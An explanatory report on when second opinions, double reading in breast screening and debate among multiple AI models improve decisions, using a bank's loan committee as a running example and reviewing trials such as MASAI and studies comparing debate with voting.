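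In the first experiment, a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people doubt it about equally whether it was right or wrong, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. In Lu and colleagues' regression, a typical participant without a second opinion followed a correct AI recommendation about 87% of the time. When a high-agreement worker contradicted the recommendation, the figure dropped to 67%. For a wrong recommendation, it dropped from 79% to 55%. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation.

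### The break-even rule

How much a second opinion has to reduce over-reliance depends on how good the AI is. If $u$ again stands for under-reliance and $o$ for over-reliance, people advised by an AI that is right with probability $p$ make the correct yes-or-no decision with probability

$$p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

If a second opinion lowers over-reliance by $a$ and raises under-reliance by $b$, accuracy changes by $(1-p)a - pb$. This is positive only when

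$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

So at 75% accuracy, over-reliance has to fall by more than three points for every point that under-reliance rises, and at 95% it has to fall by more than nineteen. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the shifts from the first experiment, 12.0 and 6.1 points, were the same for every AI.

| AI is right | Fall in over-reliance needed per point of under-reliance | Change in correct decisions per 100 |
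|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | +1.1 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −4.3 |
| 95% | 19 | −5.2 |

In that experiment, over-reliance fell by about two points for each point that under-reliance rose, which improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. At 75%, the expected loss is small, which is consistent with the experiment finding no significant change in accuracy. Lu and colleagues also conclude that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate. The lower rows of the table are only illustrative, because people may take objections less seriously if they know the AI is right 95% of the time.

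With the same shifts, the loan committee would reject 16.1% of right recommendations instead of 10%, and follow 48% of wrong ones instead of 60%. Its correct decisions would fall from 77.5 to 75.9 per 100 applications.

The rule counts every mistake equally, but a bank would not. Suppose a bank gets second opinions only when the model recommends granting a loan, and about 75% of those recommendations are right. Over-reliance then means granting a loan that goes bad, and under-reliance means turning away a good customer. If the first mistake costs five times as much as the second, the ratio the bank needs falls from 3 to 0.6, and the shifts that Lu and colleagues observed would save the bank much more than they cost it.

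Lu and colleagues suggest that reducing over-reliance may be worth some added under-reliance when the stakes are high. But under-reliance can also do serious harm when the stakes are high, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning of cancer. The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm, and that can differ between a yes and a no from the same model.

### Second opinions on stronger AI advisors

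If the bank's model were right 95% of the time, the committee would make 87.5 correct decisions per 100 if it kept its old habits, compared with 95 if it copied the model. A second opinion that let it catch every wrong recommendation would add only three correct decisions, and that gain would disappear if under-reliance rose by just over three percentage points. The committee has far more to gain from accepting good advice. It now rejects 10% of the right recommendations, and halving that share would add almost five correct decisions.

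Doctors may be in a similar position. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, and the review found no other randomised trial of this kind. But a second opinion that made those doctors more sceptical of the model would probably not have helped them.

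A stronger model also needs a stronger second advisor. Suppose a colleague who is right 75% of the time checks the 95% model, and the two err independently. They will disagree on 27.5 applications out of 100, and the model will be right on 86% of those, so most of the colleague's objections will be false alarms. If a second model is also right 95% of the time and errs independently, the two models will disagree on only 9.5 applications, and each will be right on half of them. The committee can then spend its time on those few applications.

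That list is less useful when the two models make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the second model would contradict only about two of the first model's five wrong recommendations, compared with nearly all of them if the errors were independent.

### Always or on request

Showing a second opinion with every recommendation creates many chances for people to doubt correct ones. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave 336 participants either the AI's recommendation alone or the recommendation with a button that revealed a second opinion. They hoped participants would press it mainly when the AI was wrong.

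Only about a third of those who had the button used it, 31 people in the group with high-agreement opinions and 44 in the group with low-agreement ones. Lu and colleagues compared everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't. Under-reliance was higher in both button groups, but neither over-reliance nor accuracy differed significantly.

They then matched each person who had asked at least once with someone in the no-button group who had similar recorded characteristics, such as age, education, programming knowledge and score on a short reasoning test. Among those who asked for high-agreement opinions, over-reliance was 47%, against 61% for their matches, with no significant increase in under-reliance. Their accuracy on the reviews was 73%, not significantly different from their matches' 69%. Those who asked for low-agreement opinions also over-relied less than their matches, but they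 under-relied more.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because matching only accounts for recorded characteristics, while random assignment also balances unmeasured ones on average. People who press the button may be more careful or may already distrust the AI, and such people would follow fewer wrong verdicts even without a second opinion. Nobody in the no-button group could ask for one, so there is no way to know which of them would have.

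The results for the whole group are another reason for doubt. Under-reliance rose in the whole group given the high-agreement button but apparently not among those who used it, so the increase would have to come from people who never saw a second opinion. Perhaps seeing the button made them think the AI needed checking, or perhaps the matched people weren't comparable. The bank could get a clearer answer by granting a random half of its staff's requests for a second opinion and comparing decisions between granted and refused requests, since everyone compared would have asked for one.

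Lu and colleagues suggest that the apparent benefit arose because people asked more often when the AI was wrong and because high-agreement opinions contained fewer misleading objections. The first explanation can't account for much. In the high-agreement group, people who used the button requested a second opinion on 51% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 47% of its right ones. The AI was right on 15 of 20 reviews, so about 73% of their requests concerned right verdicts, compared with 75% if they had asked at random. The second explanation is more plausible. An advisor told to always disagree would be the extreme case of a low-agreement source, whether or not people had to request its opinion.

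In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants make a forecast and then see a recommendation from a company's AI. In some rounds, a second recommendation, from a "personal" AI, appears automatically. In others, participants must complete an entry correctly within a time limit to see it. This design could help researchers learn more about requests for advice because it separates the decision to seek advice from receiving it, although people who complete the entry may still differ from those who fail.

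Software could also decide when a second opinion is worth having. Lu and colleagues propose using the AI's confidence score, so the bank would consult a colleague only about applications where the score is low. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while adding human feedback to the AI's suggestions left their reliance roughly unchanged. That is some reason to try the confidence score first, since using it takes almost no extra effort.

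People may respond differently to an advisor that sometimes gives no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares an AI that advises on all eight tasks with one that advises on only six. All the advice is correct by design, so the experiment can measure how readily people accept advice from a selective advisor, but not whether they become better at spotting bad advice.

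### Before or after committing to an answer

The committee could also write down its own decision before it sees any advice. This preserves an independent judgement, but people may then hold on to a wrong answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after controlling for who was right. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. But every participant answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show that committing to an answer made people more stubborn, since confident people might have resisted the advice anyway.

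Committing to an answer first doesn't always keep people close to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's and then gave a final one. They gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, higher than the one third typical of advice experiments. Equal weight is right for equally good, independent estimates, so this figure alone doesn't show that the experts were biased, although the paper calls it anchoring. The effect of time pressure is more worrying, because it made the experts rely more on the AI's estimate without making that estimate more reliable.

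The order also determines what an organisation can learn about its own decisions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed workers an AI recommendation after their initial choice to measure how often they adopted it. Without initial choices, researchers need a control group without advice, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) had to use for some of its data. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a case, but only 30% of people with advice do, then the advice changed the answers of a quarter of the people who would otherwise have disagreed.

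Recording first answers may change behaviour. *Barriers to AI Adoption* notes that the procedure also made clear to workers that someone could reliably track whether they adopted recommendations. A loan officer who has entered "no" must visibly change her mind to accept a "yes", and may worry about how that looks. The bank could reduce this pressure by keeping first answers private and using them only for evaluation.

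A more radical option is never to show people the advice. *Beyond AI advice* argues for combining independent human and AI judgements. Neither can then influence the other, but neither can take account of something important that the other has spotted.

### Blind to the first opinion or not

The second advisor can also judge the case with or without seeing the first opinion. Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on this choice because many programmes have two people examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and a third reader or a small group settles any disagreement, which is called *arbitration*. The German programme, for example, requires two independent radiologists and may add a consensus conference or arbitration, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based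 mammography screening*.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what a second reader added in 99,013 screens. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second reader, who didn't see the first one's decisions, recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. As in the film-review experiments, the second reader reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. Fewer cancers were missed, but there were about six and a half more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about more than 99% of women.

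In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for 34% of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blind and 33.0% of the time otherwise. Blinding made practically no difference when the first reader saw nothing suspicious, so the first reader's decision seems to have influenced the second only when it was to recall the woman.

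Copying matters because most centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, so a second reader who copies a mistaken recall prevents the arbitration that might have corrected it. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could. Of the women recalled, 22.1% and 20.6% respectively had cancer. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

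Blinding may not explain all of this, because the centres chose their own procedures. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), and they can't have copied the second reader's opinion because they gave theirs first. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls at six centres that used both procedures, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the result.

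Programmes without arbitration have a different reason to blind the second reader. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blind double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for open double reading. But blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Seeing the first opinion may be more useful to some readers than to others. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screens from a Scottish service where the second reader started blind but could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Higher agreement wasn't associated with finding fewer cancers, and it gave the arbiters less work. The paper suggests that newly qualified readers could see the first opinion to learn from it. But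 the data didn't show which second readers had looked and didn't include cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so the study could have missed some harm.

For the loan committee, these results favour giving the second advisor the application file without the model's recommendation.

### When the two opinions disagree

In the film-review experiments, participants had to settle each disagreement themselves, knowing only the two verdicts. Larger panels don't solve this problem, because participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study could barely tell right majorities from wrong ones. Screening programmes instead have someone else examine the case when there is a disagreement.

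The English data suggest that this works well. For the women whose second reader was blind, the three stages compare as follows:

| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 19,456 | 3,066 |
| Second reader | 18,103 | 3,226 |
| After arbitration | 15,149 | 3,355 |

The full procedure found more cancers and recalled fewer women than either reader alone. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of arbitration, because if the arbiters dismissed a cancer that one reader had spotted, no further tests would confirm that the reader was right. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall, to reduce recalls further. Even so, sending disputed cases to someone new seems to avoid much of the trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. This is practical because the readers disagreed on fewer than 4% of women. If two loan models disagreed on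 40% of applications, an arbiter would have too many cases to review.

Without an arbiter, the decision-maker at least needs to know why the opinions differ. Lu and colleagues recommend giving the reasons for each opinion and describing the kinds of cases each source tends to get wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studies one way to do this, by splitting an AI's advice into one evaluation of photographs and another of written specifications. When the two conflict, people at least know which evidence to check. The loan committee could ask whether the model's negative recommendation is based on the applicant's payment history or on the business plan, and then read that part of the file.

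People may not stop and think when a second opinion conflicts with an AI recommendation. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people followed AI advice to their own detriment, even though it conflicted with both their own assessment and expert advice. A rule that sends disputed applications to a third person ensures that they get another look even if the committee doesn't notice that something is wrong.

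### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested a procedure that combines AI with double reading. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

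1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists. The rest went to one.
2. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For higher-risk examinations the AI also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading, when the radiologists had instructions to turn them on.
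3. Radiologists made the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

AI-supported screening found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), while standard reading found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the standard group, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

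Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers matter, so the trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI-supported screening was better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.70.

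Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates above imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced more than two years later, in which case finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that the extra cancers included no low-grade *in situ* tumours, the type most associated with unnecessary treatment. However, Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so AI's effect on either is unknown.

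Unlike an experiment in which one person sees advice, MASAI compared two whole procedures, one with AI and usually a single radiologist, the other with two radiologists and no AI. The improvement could have come from the risk score, the marks, the extra attention to high-risk examinations or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, and the trial can't separate their effects. It also didn't record what each radiologist would have decided without the AI, so nobody can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance as Lu and colleagues did. But it measured decisions that mostly experienced radiologists made about real patients in their daily work.

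Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, so they weren't simply following the AI. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let them see the score to create a "beneficial bias", with radiologists readier to recall when the score was high and more reluctant when it was low. This makes statistical sense, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is common. It also means that the radiologists' judgements were not independent of the AI's.

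*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than conventional reading. Neither study directly compared showing the AI's results with hiding them, so they don't settle which is better. In both, however, the AI mainly directed human attention to particular cases. A bank could do the same by having its model send the riskiest tenth of applications to two loan officers, who would read each file before seeing which factors raised its risk score.

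## Letting AI advisors review each other's answers

AI models can exchange arguments about every case within minutes, whereas two radiologists rarely have time to discuss every mammogram. For example, a bank could have five models assess a loan application, read each other's reasoning and reconsider their assessments before the committee sees a recommendation. This exchange might correct one model's mistake, or it might spread it to the others.

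### How the models confer

Du and colleagues proposed *multi-agent debate* in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). The models first answer alone and then revise their answers, typically for two or three rounds. In each round, a model gets the question again, along with its own last answer and the others' full answers. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

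The instructions can be simple. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) told each model to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice" when revising its own. They didn't ask the models to defend their answers or look for flaws in the others.

In *peer review*, models are explicitly asked to criticize each other's answers. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), each model writes a solution, reviews every other model's solution, and scores its confidence in each review. The models then revise their own solutions. They can use the scores to decide which criticisms to take seriously, but this only works if reviewers are more confident when they are right.

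The *council* adds a ranking and a chair. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small open-source program called LLM Council on 22 November 2025, according to Blockchain News. In his description, which appears in Language Log's *LLM Council*, several models answer the user's question, then review and rank each other's work, and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. VentureBeat lists the default members as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chair. The models judge each other's answers on accuracy and insight without seeing who wrote them, which makes it harder for them to favour their own. Perplexity's Model Council has no such review stage.

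Ranking answers is different from voting on them. If two models recommend a loan and two oppose it, the best-written answer may rank first whichever side it takes, and the chair can ignore the ranking. The council's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model that acts as chair.

All three procedures cost more than a vote. With five models, a vote takes five calls, a debate with two rounds of revision takes fifteen, and peer review takes thirty if each review is a separate call (five answers, twenty reviews and five revisions). A council of four models takes nine. A fair comparison would set each procedure against the additional independent answers the bank could buy for the same money.

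### Why conferring need not help

Suppose three of the five models are right about an application, so a majority vote would give the right answer. Instead of voting, the models use a very crude form of discussion. A randomly chosen model adopts the answer of another randomly chosen model, and this repeats until all five agree.

At the first step, a wrong model copies a right one with probability $2/5 \times 3/4 = 30\%$, and a right model copies a wrong one with probability $3/5 \times 2/4 = 30\%$. In the remaining 40% of cases, the two models already agree, so nothing changes. The two kinds of switch are also equally likely at every other split, so the expected number of right answers stays at three. The process can only end with five right answers or none. If $P$ is the probability that it ends with five, then $5P = 3$, so the models reach the right consensus only 60% of the time.

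The example slightly favors voting because it starts with a majority of models being right. If only two models were right, the vote would be wrong, while copying would still lead to the right answer 40% of the time. A fair comparison averages over all the possible splits among five independent models that are each right 70% of the time. An immediate vote is then right on 83.7% of applications, while copying until everyone agrees is right on 70%, the same as asking one model.

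Conferring does better when models switch from wrong to right more readily than from right to wrong. Let $w$ be the chance that a model with the right answer gives it up on meeting a wrong one, divided by the chance of the opposite switch. If $k$ of $n$ models start out right, they reach the right consensus with probability

$$\frac{1-w^k}{1-w^n}$$

When $w = 1$, the models copy without bias and the probability is $k/n$, as above. The table shows the probability for other values of $w$.

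| Switches from wrong to right, compared with right to wrong | Right consensus from a 3–2 start | Right consensus on average, five models each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 23% | 43% |
| Equally likely | 60% | 70% |
| 1.45 times as likely | 80% | 84% |
| Twice as likely | 90% | 91% |
| *Immediate vote* | *100%* | *84%* |

So for these five models, conferring works better than an immediate vote only if right answers are at least about one and a half times as persuasive as wrong ones. That may well be the case when a question has a proof or a decisive fact that the other models recognise once they see it. It is less likely when both sides can make equally plausible arguments.

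*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2025) reproduces an exchange that looks much like copying. Asked what a person feels when having fun, three models answered "pleasure", "laughter" and "pleasure". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, which changed the majority answer from "pleasure" to "laughter". Each model cited the others' opinions as part of its reason.

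### The martingale result

Choi and colleagues prove a more general version of the copying result. Under certain assumptions, a model's probability of giving the right answer is a *martingale* during the debate. This means that its expected value after the next round equals its current value, although it may rise or fall in any particular debate.

The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- Each model draws its answer at random from a set of probabilities, which come from a running tally of support for each option. Formally, this is a Dirichlet distribution.
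- Every answer the model reads, including its own last one, adds one to the tally for that option. The reasons given for the answer make no difference.
- The average probability of a right answer among the models it reads equals its own. This holds if the models are identical and all read each other.

Suppose five identical models each start with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. Each model then adds all five models' answers to its tally. On average 3.5 of those answers are right, so the expected tally is 10.5 out of 15, still 70%. Each model's chance of being right rises to 11/15, or 73%, if four of the answers are right, and falls to 9/15, or 60%, if only two are.

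If the models differ, the third assumption can fail. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled tally is still a martingale if every model reads all the others and the tallies are the same size. They studied only debates in which all the models revise at once, so models that speak in turn may behave differently.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the second assumption. A model that adds one to a tally for every answer can't learn more from a proof than from a guess, so the theorem leaves open whether models can persuade each other with good arguments. It shows what happens if they only count answers, and experiments have to establish whether real models do better than that.

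The theorem also concerns the accuracy of a single model, while the panel's answer comes from a vote. A vote is more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes. Models that have influenced each other make more of the same mistakes, so a vote after the debate can be less accurate than a vote before it, even if no model has become less accurate.

### Testing debate against a vote

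Choi and colleagues ran the comparison on seven question sets covering arithmetic, school maths problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements of which of two AI responses is more helpful or less harmful. They used five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

| Average accuracy over seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
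| Vote without conferring | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds with one model combining the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting immediately worked best with both models, even though two rounds of debate took three times as many calls. Extra rounds made the results worse. The method in the bottom row, where a central model reads everyone's answers and writes a new one, is the closest to a council, and it did worse than a single model. Karpathy's council has much stronger models and a ranking stage, so it may not have this problem, but a bank that wants a chair should check that the chair does better than a simple vote count.

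Much of the difference comes from the two sets of maths problems. On arithmetic, the vote of five Qwen models was right on 99 of 100 problems, compared with 76 after two rounds of debate. Without the two maths sets, two rounds of debate scored 1.3 points higher than the vote with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama, which is effectively a tie. Voting has a special advantage in arithmetic because models that get a sum wrong usually give different wrong numbers, so the right answer can win with two votes out of five. On a yes-or-no loan decision, all the wrong answers are the same, so the right answer needs at least three votes.

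The theorem's prediction held only partly. In medicine, the Qwen models averaged 80.2% accuracy in both the first and fifth rounds of debate. In formal logic, their average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. In arithmetic, five separate runs of one Qwen model averaged 81.4%, but the debating models averaged 54.0% in the first round. Unbiased copying would not cause these drops, so something about the exchange seems to have made the models less accurate.

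Choi and colleagues then tried to bias the debate towards right answers. In one version, a model that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In another, each model had a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. With Qwen, both versions averaged about 76.3% accuracy after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% reached by voting without debate. A third version locked in any right answer once a model gave it, and raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% after five rounds. Nobody could use that version in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy the debates lost when models abandoned right answers.

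The result also held for stronger models. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and one round of debate scored within about one point of each other on all four sets tested. Five copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school maths by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate.

Some earlier papers found that debate beat voting, and Choi and colleagues suggest that faulty scoring may be part of the reason. The software that extracts each model's final answer from its text can mark a right answer wrong because of its format. Under an older scoring method, debate scored 75.3% on school maths and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told every model to put its answer in the same format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. During debate, models may have fixed their formatting after reading each other's answers, which would look like better reasoning.

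### Equal spending and mixed panels

Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods with two ways of using a single model that need little computation. In *chain-of-thought*, the model reasons step by step and answers once. In *self-consistency*, it does this several times and the most common answer is chosen. The debate methods each used about six calls per question. Four models from 2024 answered questions from nine sets on general knowledge, maths and programming, giving 36 combinations of model and question set.

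None of the five methods did significantly better than chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the combinations, even though chain-of-thought needs only one call. Self-consistency did better still, and it stayed ahead when Zhang and colleagues compared methods that used similar amounts of text. With GPT-4o mini, for example, self-consistency scored 82.1% on a general-knowledge test and Du and colleagues' debate scored 74.7%. Debate sometimes did better, as on a set of hard maths problems, where it scored 75.4% against 74.0%. Adding rounds or models mostly made no difference.

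To find out why, Zhang and colleagues counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right ones it overturned, compared with asking one model directly. Three of the methods corrected many answers but also overturned many right ones. The other two, including Du and colleagues' method, did less of both. A bank can do the same count on its old applications. If a vote is right on 83.7% of them, the break-even rule for second opinions implies that, to beat the vote, conferring has to overturn wrong majorities at more than five times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

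Du and colleagues' method did better with a mix of models. It averaged 76.7% over the nine sets when each answer came at random from GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 74.3% with GPT-4o mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone. Most of the gain came from questions that one model could solve and the other couldn't. Zhang and colleagues see mixing models as the most promising direction for debate, and point out that the mixed panel also beat the average of the two models' chain-of-thought scores.

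The models in that average performed very differently, though. In their results, GPT-4o mini with chain-of-thought averaged 77.0% with a single call per question, slightly more than the mixed panel. So a bank that knows which model is better does about as well by asking that model alone. Zhang and colleagues report that adding chain-of-thought improved the panels further, so the mixed panel might score higher if all its models reasoned step by step.

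Newer tests haven't settled the question. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews the recent work and cites Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), who found that at equal cost, debate or other ways of combining answers can do better at some budgets and self-consistency at others. It also cites a 2026 study by Pappu and colleagues of cases in which a team of models did worse than its expert member. For now, the sensible default is to collect independent answers and vote, and to let the advisors confer only if that improves results on the bank's own past cases.

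### Questions that nobody can check

All of these comparisons use questions with known answers. Conferring should work best when the models can also check an answer, since a demonstrable mistake is hard to defend. In one set of Zhang and colleagues' programming tests, a method called AgentVerse scored 85.6% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 78.1% for chain-of-thought. Unlike the other methods, AgentVerse let its models run their programs to see whether they worked, so the benefit may have come from this testing rather than from the discussion.

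Many group decisions depend on judgement instead. Qian studied debates on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The committees had two or three members. Some consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three different GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each turn, a model replied to another member, rated how far it agreed with that member's argument and restated its own answer. In some turns Qian told the model to seek common ground, in others to stress-test each position, and in the rest gave no instruction about tone.

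The tone the models were told to use strongly affected how much they said they agreed. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. A separate AI judge, which read the replies without seeing the instructions or the ratings, mostly confirmed the ratings. But the models' final choice matched their original one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

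Mixing models from different companies affected their stated positions more than their choices. On turns with hostile instructions in two-member committees, models in mixed pairs said they leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. In both kinds of pair, models switched options in between 4% and 5% of turns.

Qian also privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the other. The other member then disagreed far more often in its reply, but switched options in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

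The models sometimes switched options after another committee member objected. When a model said it strongly agreed with the objection, it switched every time in the committees with only GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed committees. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns in each kind of committee, and the models chose when to concede, so the figures don't show that agreement caused the switch. In one example, a model switched after another member pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the model hadn't considered.

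Models may stick to their answers partly because they have already stated them. Before Qwen3.8-27B gave its first answer, it assigned its eventual choice an average probability of 45.9%. At its next turn, with its own answer in the conversation, that probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes the jump to the model having stated an answer rather than to the debate, and later arguments barely changed the probability.

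This doesn't show that the debates were bad. An opinion question has no right answer, so a model that keeps its view hasn't made a mistake, and Qian didn't measure whether the arguments were useful to readers. But a committee that watches two models argue fiercely shouldn't assume that the models have tested and revised their positions. Qian suggests giving the models different information or tools, since models with the same prompt and similar knowledge can add little to each other's answers. That idea is untested, but it fits the earlier point about the branch manager.

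Loan decisions fall between programming problems and opinion questions. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, so it can measure accuracy on old cases. But no model can verify the answer when the bank makes the decision, and in that respect loan decisions are closer to opinion questions.

### A panel with assigned roles

Some designers give each advisor a different job instead of a different opinion. Choi and colleagues tried a simple version of this, telling copies of one model to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On 272 medical questions, two rounds of debate among these personas scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for an immediate vote, a difference of five questions. On school maths, with a different set of personas, the vote scored 93.7%, compared with 80.3% for debate.

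*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second chooses tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

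The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician began with a short summary, and a separate AI model released further findings only when asked. Each visit and test added to a simulated bill. This is closer to real diagnosis than a quiz that gives all the facts at once, because the diagnostician has to decide what to find out.

The panel, running on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, while 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. The panel's diagnostic costs were about 20% lower than the physicians'. Its most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly.

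The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, as doctors normally would with a baffling case. They were also generalists, and the journal picks cases that would usually go to specialists. The cases included no healthy patients or routine complaints such as colds, so the comparison couldn't show whether the panel would order needless tests for such patients.

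Comparing the panel with o3 alone is a better test of the panel arrangement itself. On its own, o3 was right on 78.6% of cases, so the roles hardly improved accuracy at the 80% setting, though they cut spending on tests by about 70%. The 85.5% configuration was about seven points more accurate than o3 alone and cost nearly as much per case in tests. It combined the conclusions of several panels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra answers rather than the roles. Comparing it with a vote among several separate runs of o3 would help separate the two effects.

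### A panel that a person can steer

In most of these procedures, people ask a question at the start and see the result at the end. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) proposes a panel in which a person can step in at any time. In its example, AI specialists in finance, marketing, law and operations recommend a product launch on a budget of 100 million, and the decision-maker then cuts the budget to 40 million. Most systems would either restart the whole discussion or carry on without working out which conclusions still hold.

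BoardroomAI keeps a map of the decision that records each piece of evidence, assumption, constraint, claim, objection and option, with links showing what depends on what. When the person changes something, software uses the links to find the affected conclusions and recalls only the specialists responsible for them. With the smaller budget, a launch based on paid advertising no longer works, but the case for regional partnerships and the legal advice don't change.

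Besides changing a constraint, the person can challenge a claim, which marks it as contested without declaring it false. They can also confirm a claim, which records that they accept it but doesn't count as evidence for it. If they override the recommendation, the system keeps any remaining objections on file. To rank the options, the system removes any that break a firm constraint and scores the rest on criteria the person has approved. The advisors' votes don't count directly toward the ranking. The system also writes a *minority report* from the unresolved objections, giving the evidence for each and what would have to be true for it to change the recommendation.

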